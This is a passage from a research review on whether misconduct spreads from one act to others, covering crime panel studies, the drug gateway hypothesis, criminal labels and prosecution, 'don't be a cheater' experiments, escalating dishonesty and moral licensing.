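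Researchers usually study the question with panel data, which record the same people's behavior at several times. A simple approach is to give each person his own baseline and check whether he offends more than usual after a year in which he offended. Heckman recommends something like this for women's employment, because without separate baselines, past work appears to affect later work even when it doesn't.

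Short records bias such comparisons in the opposite direction. If many people each toss a fair coin three times, and we calculate for each person the share of tosses right after a head that are also heads, the average share is only 42%, not 50%, so one head seems to make another less likely. This happens because a person with few tosses has few chances to repeat a head, and each person counts equally however many chances he had. A study with three interviews could therefore miss a real effect of past offending if it compared each person only with himself.

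A random-effects model instead assumes that people's baselines follow a certain distribution, such as a bell curve, and estimates how widely they vary. It works better with short records, but the results depend on the assumed distribution. The usual version also assumes that each person's baseline stays constant. If a man drinks heavily for two years after a divorce and commits crimes throughout, his crimes will be close together in time although none of them caused the next. A model with a constant baseline may then treat the first crime as a cause of the later ones. Heckman's fourth urn, whose contents change at random, illustrates this problem.

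His own results show that such assumptions matter. Among married women beyond childbearing age, having worked in the past made current employment more likely, even after he allowed for differences between them that changed over time. But methods that handled those differences poorly made the effect look much larger than it was.

In criminology, two early studies reached opposite conclusions.

- Nagin and Paternoster (1991), in *On the Relationship of Past and Future Participation in Delinquency*, used a panel with three rounds of data. After they allowed for unmeasured differences between people, past delinquency still predicted future delinquency. They concluded that the link was mainly due to state dependence.
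- Nagin and Farrington (1992), in *Stability of Criminal Potential From Childhood to Adulthood*, analyzed the convictions of 403 males from a working-class area of London between the ages of 10 and 31. They attributed the link largely to stable differences that the researchers had not measured.

Daniel Nagin worked on both studies, so their disagreement is unlikely to come from a difference in outlook. The studies used different measures and covered different ages. When a panel starts may also matter, because a teenager who is already delinquent at the first interview probably has a high baseline tendency to offend, and a model that ignores this will overstate how much the first offense affects later ones. This is less of a problem in the London data, which begin at age 10, before most boys could have had many convictions. But police miss most offenses, so convictions may be too crude a measure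 to detect an effect of one offense on the next.

Both processes probably contribute. But even firm evidence of state dependence in crime as a whole, meaning that offending itself makes later offending more likely, wouldn't show that one kind of offense leads to another.

Baker, Metcalfe and Jennings (2013), in *What are the odds?*, modeled violent, property, drug and other offenses separately, using random-effects models. People were more likely to commit a given type of offense if their previous offense was of the same type, and this held for all four kinds of criminal career in the study. People may learn a kind of crime by committing it, but a lasting tendency toward one kind could also produce this pattern. *Exploration of the Correlates of Specialization and Escalation* (2002) studied young people in custody or on parole in California in the 1980s and found that earlier violence raised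 the odds of later violence, but it attributes specialization to the offenders' own characteristics.

### Drugs as a test case

Drug researchers have asked more directly whether one behavior leads to a different one. In 1975, the sociologist Denise Kandel reported that adolescents tend to try drugs in a certain order, which *GatewayNet* describes as tobacco and alcohol, then cannabis, then LSD, amphetamines or heroin. In her surveys of high school students, about a quarter of marijuana users went on to these other drugs, compared with a few percent of students who had used only legal ones. The idea that drug use progresses in this order became known as the gateway hypothesis.

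According to Oxford University Press' *The Gateway Theory of Drug Use*, Kandel and Richard Jessor, the psychologist behind problem behavior theory, split the gateway hypothesis into three propositions. The first is that people start using drugs in a fixed order, the second is that using a drug at one stage predicts using one at the next, and the third and most controversial is that the earlier use helps cause the later use. Most studies support the second, though a 2021 study found that marijuana use did not reliably predict later use of other illicit drugs.

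The example of the hundred invented people showed that one act can predict another without causing it. An act can also consistently come first without being the cause. Suppose everyone has a chance to try cannabis at 15 but can try cocaine only at 18. Everyone who uses both will then have used cannabis first, although it leads no one to cocaine.

In 2002, Andrew Morral, Daniel McCaffrey and Susan Paddock used realistic numbers to model American adolescents who differed in their propensity to use drugs and usually had the opportunity to use marijuana before harder drugs. Marijuana had no effect on later drug use in the model, but the model still reproduced the order in which people start using drugs, the higher risk of harder drug use among marijuana users, and the even higher risk among those who use marijuana often. The researchers concluded that these patterns don't establish a gateway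 effect, but they did not rule one out.

The order in which people try drugs also depends, probably to a large extent, on which drugs are for sale. According to *GatewayNet*, after crack appeared, Kandel and a colleague revised the sequence to place it after powder cocaine.

### Common liability

Vanyukov, Tarter and colleagues (2012), in *Common liability to addiction and “gateway hypothesis”*, propose that people differ in a general liability to addiction, which accounts for much of the variation in the risk of becoming addicted to each drug. Which drug someone tries first then matters less than this general liability. The researchers find the gateway hypothesis weak in both explanatory power and evidence.

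Genetic research supports part of this. *Using Mendelian randomization to explore the gateway hypothesis* reports that in twin studies, heredity accounts for 21% to 72% of the variation in substance use. The genetic correlations between different kinds of substance use are 0.35 to 0.66, where 1 would mean that the same genetic influences affect both and 0 that they share none. The overlap is considerable, but some influences may be specific to each drug, much as Osgood and colleagues found for problem behaviors. The overlap doesn't prove a common liability, because if genes made people smoke and smoking led them to cannabis, the same genes would be associated with both.

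In 2003, Michael Lynskey and his colleagues studied 311 pairs of Australian same-sex twins in which one twin had used cannabis before age 17 and the other had not. The early users' odds of later drug use, drug problems and alcohol dependence were 2.1 to 5.2 times those of their twins. Family background can't easily explain the difference, since both twins grew up in the same family. Genes can't easily explain it either, because the results were similar for identical and fraternal twins.

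This twin evidence is some of the best for a gateway effect in people, but it leaves other explanations open. *Modulation of the Endocannabinoid System* describes Kandel's objection that life experiences might connect early cannabis use with later cocaine use. For instance, one twin may have made friends at 15 who gave him cannabis and later cocaine. His early cannabis use would then be a sign of the friendship, not a cause of his cocaine use.

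Even a true gateway effect could work through circumstances. Someone who buys cannabis illegally may meet dealers who also sell cocaine. Using cannabis would then make him more likely to use cocaine, but only as long as the same people sold both.

Long-term studies of drug use have the same strengths and weaknesses as panel studies of crime. *Cannabis Use during Adolescent Development* describes a 25-year study of people born in New Zealand as compelling evidence for the gateway hypothesis. In that study, David Fergusson and his colleagues found that cannabis use was still associated with other illicit drug use after they allowed for fixed differences between people. The association was strongest in the mid-teens and weakened with age. But a method that removes only fixed differences can't remove the effect of a new group of friends.

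### Mice and nicotine

Researchers can't assign teenagers to take drugs, so some have used mice instead. In 2011, Amir Levine and colleagues, including Kandel, gave mice nicotine for a week before giving them cocaine. These mice responded more strongly to the cocaine than mice that had not had nicotine. Giving cocaine first did not increase the response to nicotine. The researchers traced the effect to changes in how tightly DNA is packed in part of the brain, which made it easier for cocaine to switch on a gene involved in addiction.

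The researchers decided which mice received nicotine, so differences in propensity between the mice can't explain the result, and the experiment demonstrates spillover. *“Gateway hypothesis” and early drug use* treats such experiments as support for the hypothesis but describes the evidence from people as mixed. However, the mice did not choose to try cocaine. The experiment suggests that nicotine might make cocaine more rewarding to someone who has already taken it, but it provides much less evidence about whether smokers are more likely to try cocaine.

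The mechanism is also specific to drugs. A brain change that strengthens the response to cocaine gives no reason to expect shoplifting to lead to assault. This may be why the only case Osgood and colleagues found of one problem behavior leading to another was marijuana use leading to the use of other drugs.

### Different countries and new products

If cannabis itself led people to harder drugs, the link should be similar wherever people use it. *Evaluating the drug use "gateway" theory using cross-national data* (2010), by Louisa Degenhardt and colleagues, tested this with surveys from 17 countries with different levels of drug use. The link between alcohol, tobacco or cannabis and later illicit drug use varied in strength with how common the earlier drug was in each country. The researchers concluded that the gateway pattern at least partly reflects unmeasured common causes, and that preventing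 use of a particular gateway drug may not greatly reduce use of later ones.

A common liability helps explain this variation. Where few people use cannabis, those who do are likely to be unusually willing to take risks, so their cannabis use is a strong sign that they will try other drugs. Where many people use it, it is a weaker sign. Countries also differ in many other ways, including which drugs people can buy, so the comparison is only suggestive.

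E-cigarettes have revived the debate, because teenagers who use them are more likely to start smoking. *Critical appraisal of the European Union Scientific Committee on Health*, which argues against a gateway effect, cites a one-year Canadian study of 19,130 young people. That study concluded that shared factors plausibly account for a substantial part of the higher rate of smoking among e-cigarette users. A European Respiratory Society review also described shared risk factors as a likely alternative explanation.

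National trends are also evidence against a large gateway effect from vaping to smoking. In the National Youth Tobacco Survey, the share of American high school students who currently used e-cigarettes rose from 1.5% in 2011 to 27.5% in 2019, while the share who smoked cigarettes fell from 15.8% to 5.8%. These trends don't rule out a small gateway effect, because smoking was already declining and might have fallen faster without e-cigarettes.

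Evidence on cannabis is harder to interpret. *Revisiting the Gateway Drug Hypothesis for Cannabis* surveyed 3,900 cannabis users in Japan, where the law on cannabis is strict. Most had tried tobacco and alcohol first. Among those whose third drug was cannabis, more than half went on to use something else and nearly half did not. The researchers nonetheless conclude that cannabis rarely leads to other drugs. The survey recruited people through social media and had no comparison group of people who had never used cannabis, so it can't show whether the users would have tried other drugs anyway.

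Legalization provides a better test, since it affects cannabis use for reasons unrelated to any one person's character. In 2023, Stephanie Zellers and her colleagues compared American adult twins living in different states. Twins in states where recreational cannabis was legal used it more often than their co-twins elsewhere, but did not have more of the other problems the researchers measured, including cannabis addiction. This counts against a large spillover from cannabis use to other problems among adults, but it is weaker evidence about teenagers, who are at the age when most people first try drugs.

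### From minor to serious delinquency

The gateway hypothesis has a counterpart in research on delinquency. In the 1990s, the psychologist Rolf Loeber and his colleagues, who followed boys in Pittsburgh for years, proposed that disruptive behavior develops along three pathways, each leading from minor acts to more serious ones.

| Pathway | Early acts | Later acts | Most serious acts |
|---|---|---|---|
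| Authority conflict | Stubbornness | Defiance and disobedience | Truancy, running away, staying out late |
| Covert | Frequent lying, shoplifting | Vandalism, setting fires | Burglary, fraud, serious theft |
| Overt | Bullying, annoying others | Fighting | Assault, robbery, rape |

Many boys go no further than the early acts, and some follow more than one pathway. The model can therefore account for both specialists and generalists. A boy who follows only the overt pathway will mostly commit violent offenses, while one who follows both the overt and covert pathways will have a mixed record.

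A pathway describes the order in which behaviors appear, but as with drug use, the order doesn't show whether one behavior leads to the next. Minor acts are common and can start young, while burglary is rare and usually comes later. If 60% of boys shoplift at some point, about 60% of burglars will have shoplifted even if the two are unrelated. To show that shoplifting leads to burglary, researchers would have to show that preventing boys from shoplifting made them less likely to become burglars.

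In *Violent and Nonviolent Youth Offenders*, Lai, Zeng and Chu (2015) tested whether some young offenders specialize in violence while others combine it with other crimes. After excluding sexual offenders, they studied 3,657 people aged 12 to 18 who were on probation or in custody in Singapore, and checked for new offenses over an average of nearly four years.

| | Nonviolent offenses only | Violent offenses only | Both |
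|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 2,454 | 727 | 476 |
| Average number of offenses | 2.8 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Later violent offense | 10.5% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| Later nonviolent offense | 35.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% |

Young people whose only offenses were violent were not significantly more likely to later commit a violent offense than those who had never committed one. They were more than twice as likely to commit a later nonviolent offense as a violent one. Few seem to have specialized in violence, although most had committed only one or two offenses, which is too few to tell.

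Those who had committed both kinds of offense were the most likely to commit either kind again. Each kind may encourage the other, but the same result would appear if this group were simply more prone to crime from the start. They had committed almost three times as many offenses as the violent-only group, and they scored higher on a measure of risk that covers family, school, friends and attitudes.

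## Does being labeled a deviant, or seeing oneself as one, spread misconduct?

Official labels such as a criminal record probably lead to more offending, at least among people facing a first, minor charge. There is little evidence on whether labels also lead to new kinds of offending, and even less on whether they work by changing how people see themselves.

Labeling theory, in sociology, is the idea that society's reaction can make an offender worse. In 1938 Frank Tannenbaum argued that describing a young person as a criminal tends to bring out the traits people complain about. In 1951 Edwin Lemert distinguished occasional rule-breaking, which he called primary deviation, from secondary deviation, which people commit because of how others have reacted to them. Howard Becker's *Outsiders* (1963) described public labeling as a decisive step toward a lasting pattern of deviance.

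Labeling begins when someone notices an act. Teachers, neighbors or police then treat the person as a deviant in general. If a shopkeeper catches a boy stealing, for example, they also expect him to lie and fight. Classmates and employers avoid him, which leaves him fewer chances to live conventionally, and eventually he may accept the role of deviant. This would be a form of state dependence, and because the label is so general, it could lead someone labeled for one kind of misconduct to commit others.

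*Does contact with the justice system deter or promote future delinquency?* (Motz, Barnes and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways a label could spread misconduct. The label could close off opportunities, since employers, landlords and universities turn away people with records, and parents may ban a delinquent teenager from their homes, which pushes him toward other delinquents. It could also lead a person to think of himself as a criminal and act accordingly.

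If a court sealed a man's record, he could find work again, but he might still see himself as a criminal. The self-concept route is the only one that resembles a change of character, and the only one that could have a counterpart in a language model, which has no job or friends to lose.

Deterrence theory predicts, contrary to labeling theory, that punishment reduces offending by teaching offenders that crime has bad consequences. Comparing people with and without records can't show which theory is right, because those with records usually offended more to begin with. In 1990, Douglas Smith and Raymond Paternoster compared young people sent to court with others whom officials had diverted from it. In an ordinary statistical analysis, court appeared to increase later offending, but the effect vanished once the researchers accounted for how officials had chosen whom to send.

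### Criminal records and later offending

Florida judges can withhold a formal conviction from people found guilty of a felony and sentenced to probation. Those people keep their civil rights and can apply for jobs without a felony conviction for the offense. *The labeling of convicted felons and its consequences for recidivism* (Chiricos, Barrick and colleagues, 2007) compared probationers with and without the formal conviction. Among the nearly 96,000 probationers, according to Florida State University's *When Criminal Label Closes Doors, Felons More Likely to Re-offend*, those with the conviction were more likely to reoffend within two years.

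Judges had withheld convictions in about half of such cases. They presumably favored defendants who seemed less likely to reoffend, and the researchers could adjust only for differences that appear in the records. The comparison counted reoffending of any kind, so it can't show whether a convicted burglar went on to commit more burglaries or different crimes. Barrick (2007), in *Being Labeled a Felon and Its Consequences for Recidivism*, found that the label seemed to do more harm to first-time offenders than to experienced ones, and more to property offenders than to drug or violent offenders.

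Random assignment prevents officials' choices about whom to process from biasing the comparison. *Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg, 2010) reviewed 29 controlled trials, with 7,304 juveniles, that compared formal processing by the justice system with handling cases in some other way. Processing did not reduce crime, and almost all the results pointed toward more crime, whether measured by how many juveniles reoffended, how often, how seriously, or by what they reported themselves.

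None of those measures counts new kinds of offense, though an increase in severity could reflect a move from shoplifting to robbery, for example. The trials also can't isolate the label's effect, because any counseling that juveniles received instead of going to court could explain part of the difference.

In *Misdemeanor Prosecution*, Agan, Doleac and Harvey (2021) used how the district attorney's office schedules its prosecutors in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston. Prosecutors there handle whatever cases come up in their courtroom that day, and some are more lenient than others, so whether the office prosecutes someone for trespassing or petty theft depends partly on luck.

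Suppose a lenient prosecutor drops 30% of cases and a strict one drops 10%, and their defendants are alike on average. Any later difference between the two groups should then come from the 20% of defendants whose cases only the lenient prosecutor would drop. If the strict prosecutor's defendants are 5.8 percentage points more likely to face a new criminal complaint, prosecution must have raised the risk for those borderline defendants by 5.8 / 0.20, or 29 percentage points.

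The study's estimate is a difference of 29 percentage points, which implies that about 55% of borderline defendants faced a new complaint within two years if the office prosecuted them, and about 26% if it didn't. Nonprosecution also reduced the number of new complaints by 60%.

The criminal record seems to be the main reason prosecution leads to more new complaints. In Massachusetts, a case that the prosecutor drops before arraignment leaves no entry in the state's criminal records, while a prosecuted case leaves one even without a conviction. According to a Colorado state summary of the Massachusetts study, 74% of the prosecuted cases ended without a conviction. Nonprosecution cut the likelihood of a new complaint by 81% among defendants with no earlier record, but had no clear effect among those who already had one.

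The estimate applies only to the roughly 10% of defendants whose prosecution depended on which prosecutor was on duty. The data lacked the prosecutor's name in 67% of otherwise eligible cases, but the link between nonprosecution and later complaints was nearly identical in cases with and without a name.

According to New York University's *Prosecuting Nonviolent Misdemeanors Increases Rearrest Rates, New Study Shows*, all the original charges were for nonviolent misdemeanors, but some later arrests were for violent crimes and felonies. Some defendants therefore went on to different kinds of crime, though this may only reflect how often they offended.

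The Suffolk County results also fit a simpler explanation than either route in labeling theory. Agan and colleagues point out that people with a clean record have a reason to protect it, so losing it gives them less reason to obey the law, even if no employer has turned them down and their view of themselves hasn't changed. Lost job opportunities probably matter too, because field experiments have found that employers are less likely to call back applicants with misdemeanor records. A separate study in Texas found that first-time felony defendants who avoided a conviction were later more likely to have a job and less likely to be convicted of a new offense.

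### Twins with different records

Motz and his coauthors measured the variety of misconduct directly. They studied 1,903 British twins who reported at age 18 which of 13 kinds of misconduct, including fighting, shoplifting and truancy, they had engaged in over the past year. Each twin's score was the number of kinds reported, which averaged about two. The paper describes a higher score as more acts, but shoplifting twice counts the same as shoplifting once.

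The researchers looked at three forms of contact with the justice system: a night in police custody, jail or prison; a police caution or conviction before age 17; and an anti-social behaviour order (ASBO). An ASBO was a civil order, often prompted by neighbors' complaints, that banned someone from certain acts or places. It was close to a pure label because it was not meant as a punishment.

The table shows how many more kinds of misconduct the twins with each form of contact reported. Every column except the first adjusts for earlier differences, including misconduct at age 12, self-control and IQ.

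| Form of contact | People with contact | Compared with everyone else | After adjustment | Compared with their own twin | Compared with an identical twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night in custody | 101 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| ASBO | 27 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Caution or conviction | 136 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

For cautions and convictions, comparing twins removed about 70% of the original difference, which suggests that most of it had other causes, such as family background or genes. The remaining difference was positive, but for identical twins it could be due to chance (p = 0.079).

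The larger estimates are less trustworthy. The twins did not say when they had spent a night in custody or received an ASBO, so some of the misconduct they reported may have happened before then. Only six pairs of identical twins differed in whether they had an ASBO. Police records establish the order of events for cautions and convictions, and the estimate based on them is the smallest.

Another problem for all three is that the adjustment uses misconduct at age 12, but most of the contact presumably came later. New friends made in between could explain both the record and the later misconduct, as with the Australian twins who used cannabis early.

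This twin study is still the best evidence that official contact is associated with a wider range of misconduct in the same person, but it can't rule out that the range grows only because the person offends more often. Motz and his coauthors also say they could not test whether contact affects the behavior that led to it differently from other behaviors. Kaplan (1992) mentions an earlier study in which police and mental health intervention each increased juvenile delinquency, and the effects differed by the form of deviance.

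In American twins, by contrast, *Challenging Assumptions* (Nedelec and Silver, 2018) found no link between contact with the justice system and later crime. The study included milder contact, such as a police stop, and measured crime at least six years afterward, so a temporary effect could have faded by then. Both studies can be right if labels matter mostly in adolescence and for a few years.

### Seeing oneself through other people's eyes

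Records of prosecutions and arrests don't show how defendants see themselves. Matsueda (1992), in *Reflected Appraisals, Parental Labeling, and Delinquency*, studied informal labels using the National Youth Survey. His theory is that children learn who they are partly from how they think parents, teachers and friends see them. A boy whose parents regard him as a troublemaker may come to believe that everyone does, and may then behave like one. The survey supported this theory, as young people who thought others saw them as rule violators were more delinquent.

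Seeing oneself as a "rule violator" could spread misconduct, because the term covers theft as well as fighting. But teenagers who break rules often know that others have noticed, so some of the link between self-image and misconduct will come from behavior shaping self-image.

*Reconsidering Labels and Primary Deviance* later applied Matsueda's method to the same survey, separating adolescents who were already delinquent from those who were not. Labels and self-image explained continued delinquency better than they explained its start, as Lemert's distinction would predict. The evidence is therefore weakest on whether a deviant self-image leads people to kinds of misconduct they have not tried before, which is the step that matters most here.

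### "Don't be a cheater"

Experiments can change how much an act seems to say about a person. In *When cheating would make you a cheater* (Bryan, Adams and Monin, 2013), the only difference between groups was whether the instructions used a verb or a noun. In the first experiment, 53 people at Stanford thought of a number from 1 to 10 and then learned that they would receive $5 if it was even. The experimenter had told some that nobody could know "whether you're cheating" and others that nobody could know "whether you're a cheater". In the first group 52% claimed an even number, compared with 23% in the second. Among 26 other people who had no reward to gain, 19% picked an even number. (The draft of the paper says "odd" here, evidently by mistake.)

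The next two experiments took place online. Participants tossed a coin ten times and received a dollar for each head they reported, so an honest group should average about five heads. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, repeated the last experiment in Japan with a much larger sample and smaller payments.

| Experiment | People | "Don't cheat" | "Don't be a cheater" | No message |
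|---|---|---|---|---|
| University volunteers | 79 | 5.49 | 4.88 | |
| American Facebook users | 99 | 6.22 | 5.23 | 6.31 |
| Japanese online workers | 768 | 5.22 | 4.86 | 5.33 |

Asking people not to be a "cheater" reduced cheating in all three experiments, while "don't cheat" worked no better than giving no instruction. The effect was 0.22 standard deviations in Japan, much smaller than the 0.71 among the Facebook users. Guo and colleagues also describe five Israeli experiments by Savir and Gamliel, with a combined estimate of 0.17. The effect is probably real but small, and the original samples exaggerated it.

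The Japanese researchers worried that "don't be a cheater" worked only because it sounds odd in Japanese and so draws attention. In a second experiment, they had some participants pick out the phrase "don't cheat" from three sentences, to make sure they had read it. This did not reduce cheating, which counts against that explanation.

Bryan and colleagues conclude that people avoid cheating when it would make them a kind of person they don't want to be. This supports one premise of the self-concept route, that people care what their acts imply about them. But participants saw the word "cheater" before they acted, as a warning, whereas labeling theory concerns people who have already acted. The researchers suggest that someone who reads "don't be a cheater" and cheats anyway might come to see himself as a cheater and cheat more, but they did not test this. The only misconduct they measured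 was false reporting in the game.

Research on good behavior gives some reason to take the risk seriously. Guo and colleagues describe experiments in which children helped more when asked to "be helpers" than when asked "to help". They also describe later work in which the "helper" wording could backfire after a setback. A child who has failed at helping may conclude that he isn't a helper.

Tests of the self-image theory behind this work have had mixed results. *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (Mazar, Amir and Ariely, 2008) proposed that people cheat only as much as they can while still seeing themselves as honest, so a moral reminder should make them cheat less. In 19 replications with 4,674 people, those who received a moral reminder did not cheat less than those who didn't.

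*The positive effect of moral self-concept on fraudulent behavior* (2025) notes that few experiments have tried to change people's moral self-image directly. It reports that people who saw themselves as more moral committed more fraud. If this is right, lowering someone's moral self-image might make him more honest for a while, perhaps because he wants to make up for what he has done, but a teenager who has been told for years that he is a criminal may react differently.

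## Do small dishonest acts lead to larger ones?

In some laboratory games, small dishonest acts lead to larger ones of the same kind. In others, people who start small end up less corrupt than people who suddenly face a large temptation. Hardly any experiments test whether a dishonest act leads to a different kind of misconduct.

A label can affect what someone does next only if other people notice the act. Psychologists have also asked whether an undiscovered act can change a person's later behavior, and they have made two opposing predictions.

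Dishonesty could escalate in two ways. Lying makes most people uneasy, which limits how much they lie. If that unease weakens with repetition, as reactions to unpleasant pictures do, a person can tell a bigger lie next time without feeling any worse. His lies could also grow if he comes to see himself as dishonest.

The second prediction is that people keep a rough balance between good and bad acts. After a good deed they feel freer to do a bad one, which psychologists call moral licensing. After a bad deed they try to make up for it by behaving better, so someone who has padded an expense claim should be more honest for a while. If this balancing were strong, it would work against the clustering of misconduct, because each offense would make the next a little less likely.

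### Lies about a jar of pennies

Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, tested the first prediction on 55 adults in London. Each participant looked at photographs of glass jars holding between £15 and £35 in pennies, and advised a partner, played by an actor, how much money was in each.

In some rounds, both of them earned the most when the advice was accurate, and the researchers used these answers to learn how much the participant thought each jar held. In other rounds, overstating the amount earned more money for the participant at the partner's expense, for both of them, or for the partner at the participant's expense. Participants believed the partner did not know these rules. Each condition lasted 60 rounds, with no feedback.

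On average, participants overstated the amount by about £7 when doing so earned them money at their partner's expense, and by about £13 when it earned money for both. They hardly lied when lying would have cost them money. The lies grew over the 60 rounds in both conditions where they gained.

In a second experiment with 25 people, lies that helped only the participant grew, while lies that helped only the partner did not, although both kinds started at a similar size. The growth is therefore unlikely to have come from tiredness or a habit of giving ever higher numbers.

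The researchers also recorded brain activity in 25 people in the first experiment, looking at regions that respond to emotion, mainly the amygdala. The response to each pound of dishonesty shrank over the rounds when lying paid the participant at the partner's expense. The more it shrank from one round to the next, the more the participant's lie grew in the round after that.

This fits the idea that people get used to lying. But the sample was small, the statistical evidence for the two main results was only moderate (p = 0.027 and p = 0.021), and the amygdala responds to many things besides guilt. Garrett and colleagues describe the emotional interpretation as speculation.

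The design also can't show that the early lies caused the later ones. Everybody could lie from the start, so participants may have grown bolder because they had played longer and nothing had gone wrong. A stricter test needs a comparison group that faces the large temptation without facing small ones first.

### Gradual and sudden temptation

Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) made this kind of comparison in *The slippery slope* and found more cheating when temptation grew gradually than when it came suddenly. According to a summary by the Police Registration and Services Board in Victoria, Australia, they ran four experiments and argue that people justify small wrongs more easily than large ones. They attribute this to moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people persuade themselves that a wrong act is acceptable. On this account, someone who has excused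 a small wrong needs only a slightly better excuse for a slightly larger one.

The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* reports that in one of the experiments, thinking about risks and bad outcomes just before an opportunity to cheat prevented cheating. This suggests that small dishonest acts do not automatically lead to larger ones.

*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), by Nils Köbis and colleagues, reports the opposite result from four experiments, the first of which was a five-round auction game. Participants were more likely to engage in severe corruption when they could do so straight away than when they had first engaged in minor forms of it. The researchers kept the payoffs constant, and differences in how participants judged the acts did not explain the result either.

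In the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, Köbis suggests that people may be reluctant to act corruptly repeatedly, especially when the decisions come in quick succession. They would rather do it once and take the benefit, since bribing an official in three small steps means feeling like a briber each time.

Another study of repeated decisions, *Predictors of Bribe-Taking*, found no escalation. Participants became less likely to take a bribe as the trials went on, although larger bribes tempted them more. Someone who had taken one bribe was somewhat more likely to take the next, but lasting differences in honesty between people could produce that pattern even if the first bribe had no effect.

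These results may differ because small dishonest acts lead to larger ones only when the temptation grows. In Welsh's experiments, the rewards for cheating rose over the rounds, so people had a growing reason to cheat as well as more past cheating behind them. In the bribery experiments, the gradual route offered no extra money. However, Garrett and colleagues found that lies grew even when the rewards did not rise systematically.

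None of these experiments seems to have had a large independent replication, which matters because research on dishonesty has a poor record. In 2021 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted a well-known paper on honesty pledges after other researchers found signs that someone had fabricated data in one of its experiments. In an experiment by Mazar and his coauthors, people who had recalled the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer problems than others, according to the *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*. Later replications did not find this moral-reminder effect.

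### Moral licensing

The best-known evidence for balancing concerns prejudice. Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice*, gave some participants a chance to show that they were not prejudiced. Participants who had been able to reject openly sexist claims were more willing to prefer a man for a job usually seen as men's work. Those who had been able to choose a woman or a Black candidate for one job were more likely to reject a member of the same group for another. In a third experiment, the effect occurred even when the audience did not know about the earlier answers, so reputation can't be the whole explanation.

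*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 similar studies, with 7,397 participants, and estimated the effect at 0.31 standard deviations. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that many weak results never appeared in journals.

Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for the missing results. They compared the data from this meta-analysis and a later one, and reanalyzed the larger set with two methods. Small studies reach significance only if their effects are large, so the first method plots each study's effect against its margin of error and estimates the effect in a study with no error. The result was −0.05, or no licensing. The second method estimates how much more likely researchers are to report a significant result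 than a nonsignificant one, and adjusts the average for this, which gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott think the first figure may be too low and the second too high.

Larger replications point to the lower part of that range. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, describe one in which a group of laboratories repeated an experiment by Monin and Miller with 3,286 people. The original effect was 0.87 standard deviations, so about 81% of people with moral credentials would score above the average person without them. The new estimate was 0.15, which lowers the share to about 56%.

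*Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated the job-candidate experiment with 932 Americans. In the ethnicity scenario, the effect was 0.02 to 0.08. In the gender scenario, people with credentials showed about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations less bias than people without them.

*Moral Licensing*, a talk by Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), reported replications of studies drawn at random from the literature, which avoids the objection that replicators choose weak studies. The team ran each study online with 2.5 times the original number of participants. Of 25 findings, two showed licensing (one only marginally significant), five showed the opposite, with good behavior leading to more good behavior, and 18 showed no effect. In the original studies, 73% of the findings had shown licensing. The typical original study was so small that it had only an 11% chance of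 detecting an effect of the size the replications found.

Licensing may be stronger when somebody is watching. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 people and found an effect size of 0.65 when participants were observed and 0.13 when they were not. People may behave worse after a good deed more because they expect observers to forgive them than because they feel they have earned the right to. That would be hard to reconcile with Monin and Miller's third experiment, but that experiment was also small by current standards.

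### After a bad act

Studies of licensing start with a good act, so they offer little evidence about what follows a bad one. Ferguson and her coauthors therefore also analyzed experiments that induced randomly chosen people to do, recall or imagine something wrong. These experiments come close to a test that criminologists can't run, in which a researcher chooses who commits the first offense.

A meta-analysis combined 132 results from 14,443 people. After a bad act, people did 0.27 standard deviations more good than a comparison group, although this difference may shrink to zero after correction for unreported studies. Only 18 results concerned further bad behavior, which was on average almost the same in both groups (0.02 standard deviations higher after a bad act). The meta-analysis found no reliable evidence, under any conditions, that one bad act leads to another.

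Eighteen small studies give an imprecise estimate. If 20% of the comparison group would cheat, the true figure after a bad act could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 29%. Many of the bad acts were also mild. In 43 of the 132 results, the participant had only failed to do something good, for instance by refusing to volunteer. Most of these experiments induced only one bad act, while Garrett's explanation requires repetition. They are therefore better evidence against a large effect of a single act than against gradual escalation.

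The evidence for escalation is clearer for good behavior. Across 37 results, people who had agreed to a small request for help were more likely to agree to a larger one, by 0.44 standard deviations. But Ferguson and her coauthors know of no large replication of this effect either.

### The same misconduct or a different kind

*How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* defines the slippery slope as repeating and escalating unethical behavior, which would cover a move from lying to theft, but its experiments test a narrower range of behavior.

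Two studies that Ferguson and colleagues describe did measure a different kind of behavior afterward. In one, by Carlsmith and Gross (1969), participants who believed they had given someone painful electric shocks were more likely to volunteer for an environmental campaign. In the other, by Mazar and Zhong (2010), people who had chosen environmentally friendly products cheated more, but a later team failed to replicate this.

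| Experiment | First act | Behavior measured afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Garrett and colleagues | Overstating the money in a jar | Overstating it by more |
| Welsh and colleagues | Minor cheating | More serious cheating |
| Köbis and colleagues | Minor corruption | Severe corruption |
| Monin and Miller | Showing a lack of prejudice | Showing prejudice |
| Mazar and Zhong | Choosing green products | Cheating |
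| Carlsmith and Gross | Apparently giving electric shocks | Volunteering |

In the three experiments where a bad act came before a chance to do another, the later act was a more serious version of the first. The two experiments that involved different kinds of behavior either began or ended with a good act.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether moral credentials license prejudice less when they come from a different area of morality, and found no evidence that they do. But the credentials had no consistent effect, so we can learn little from this comparison.

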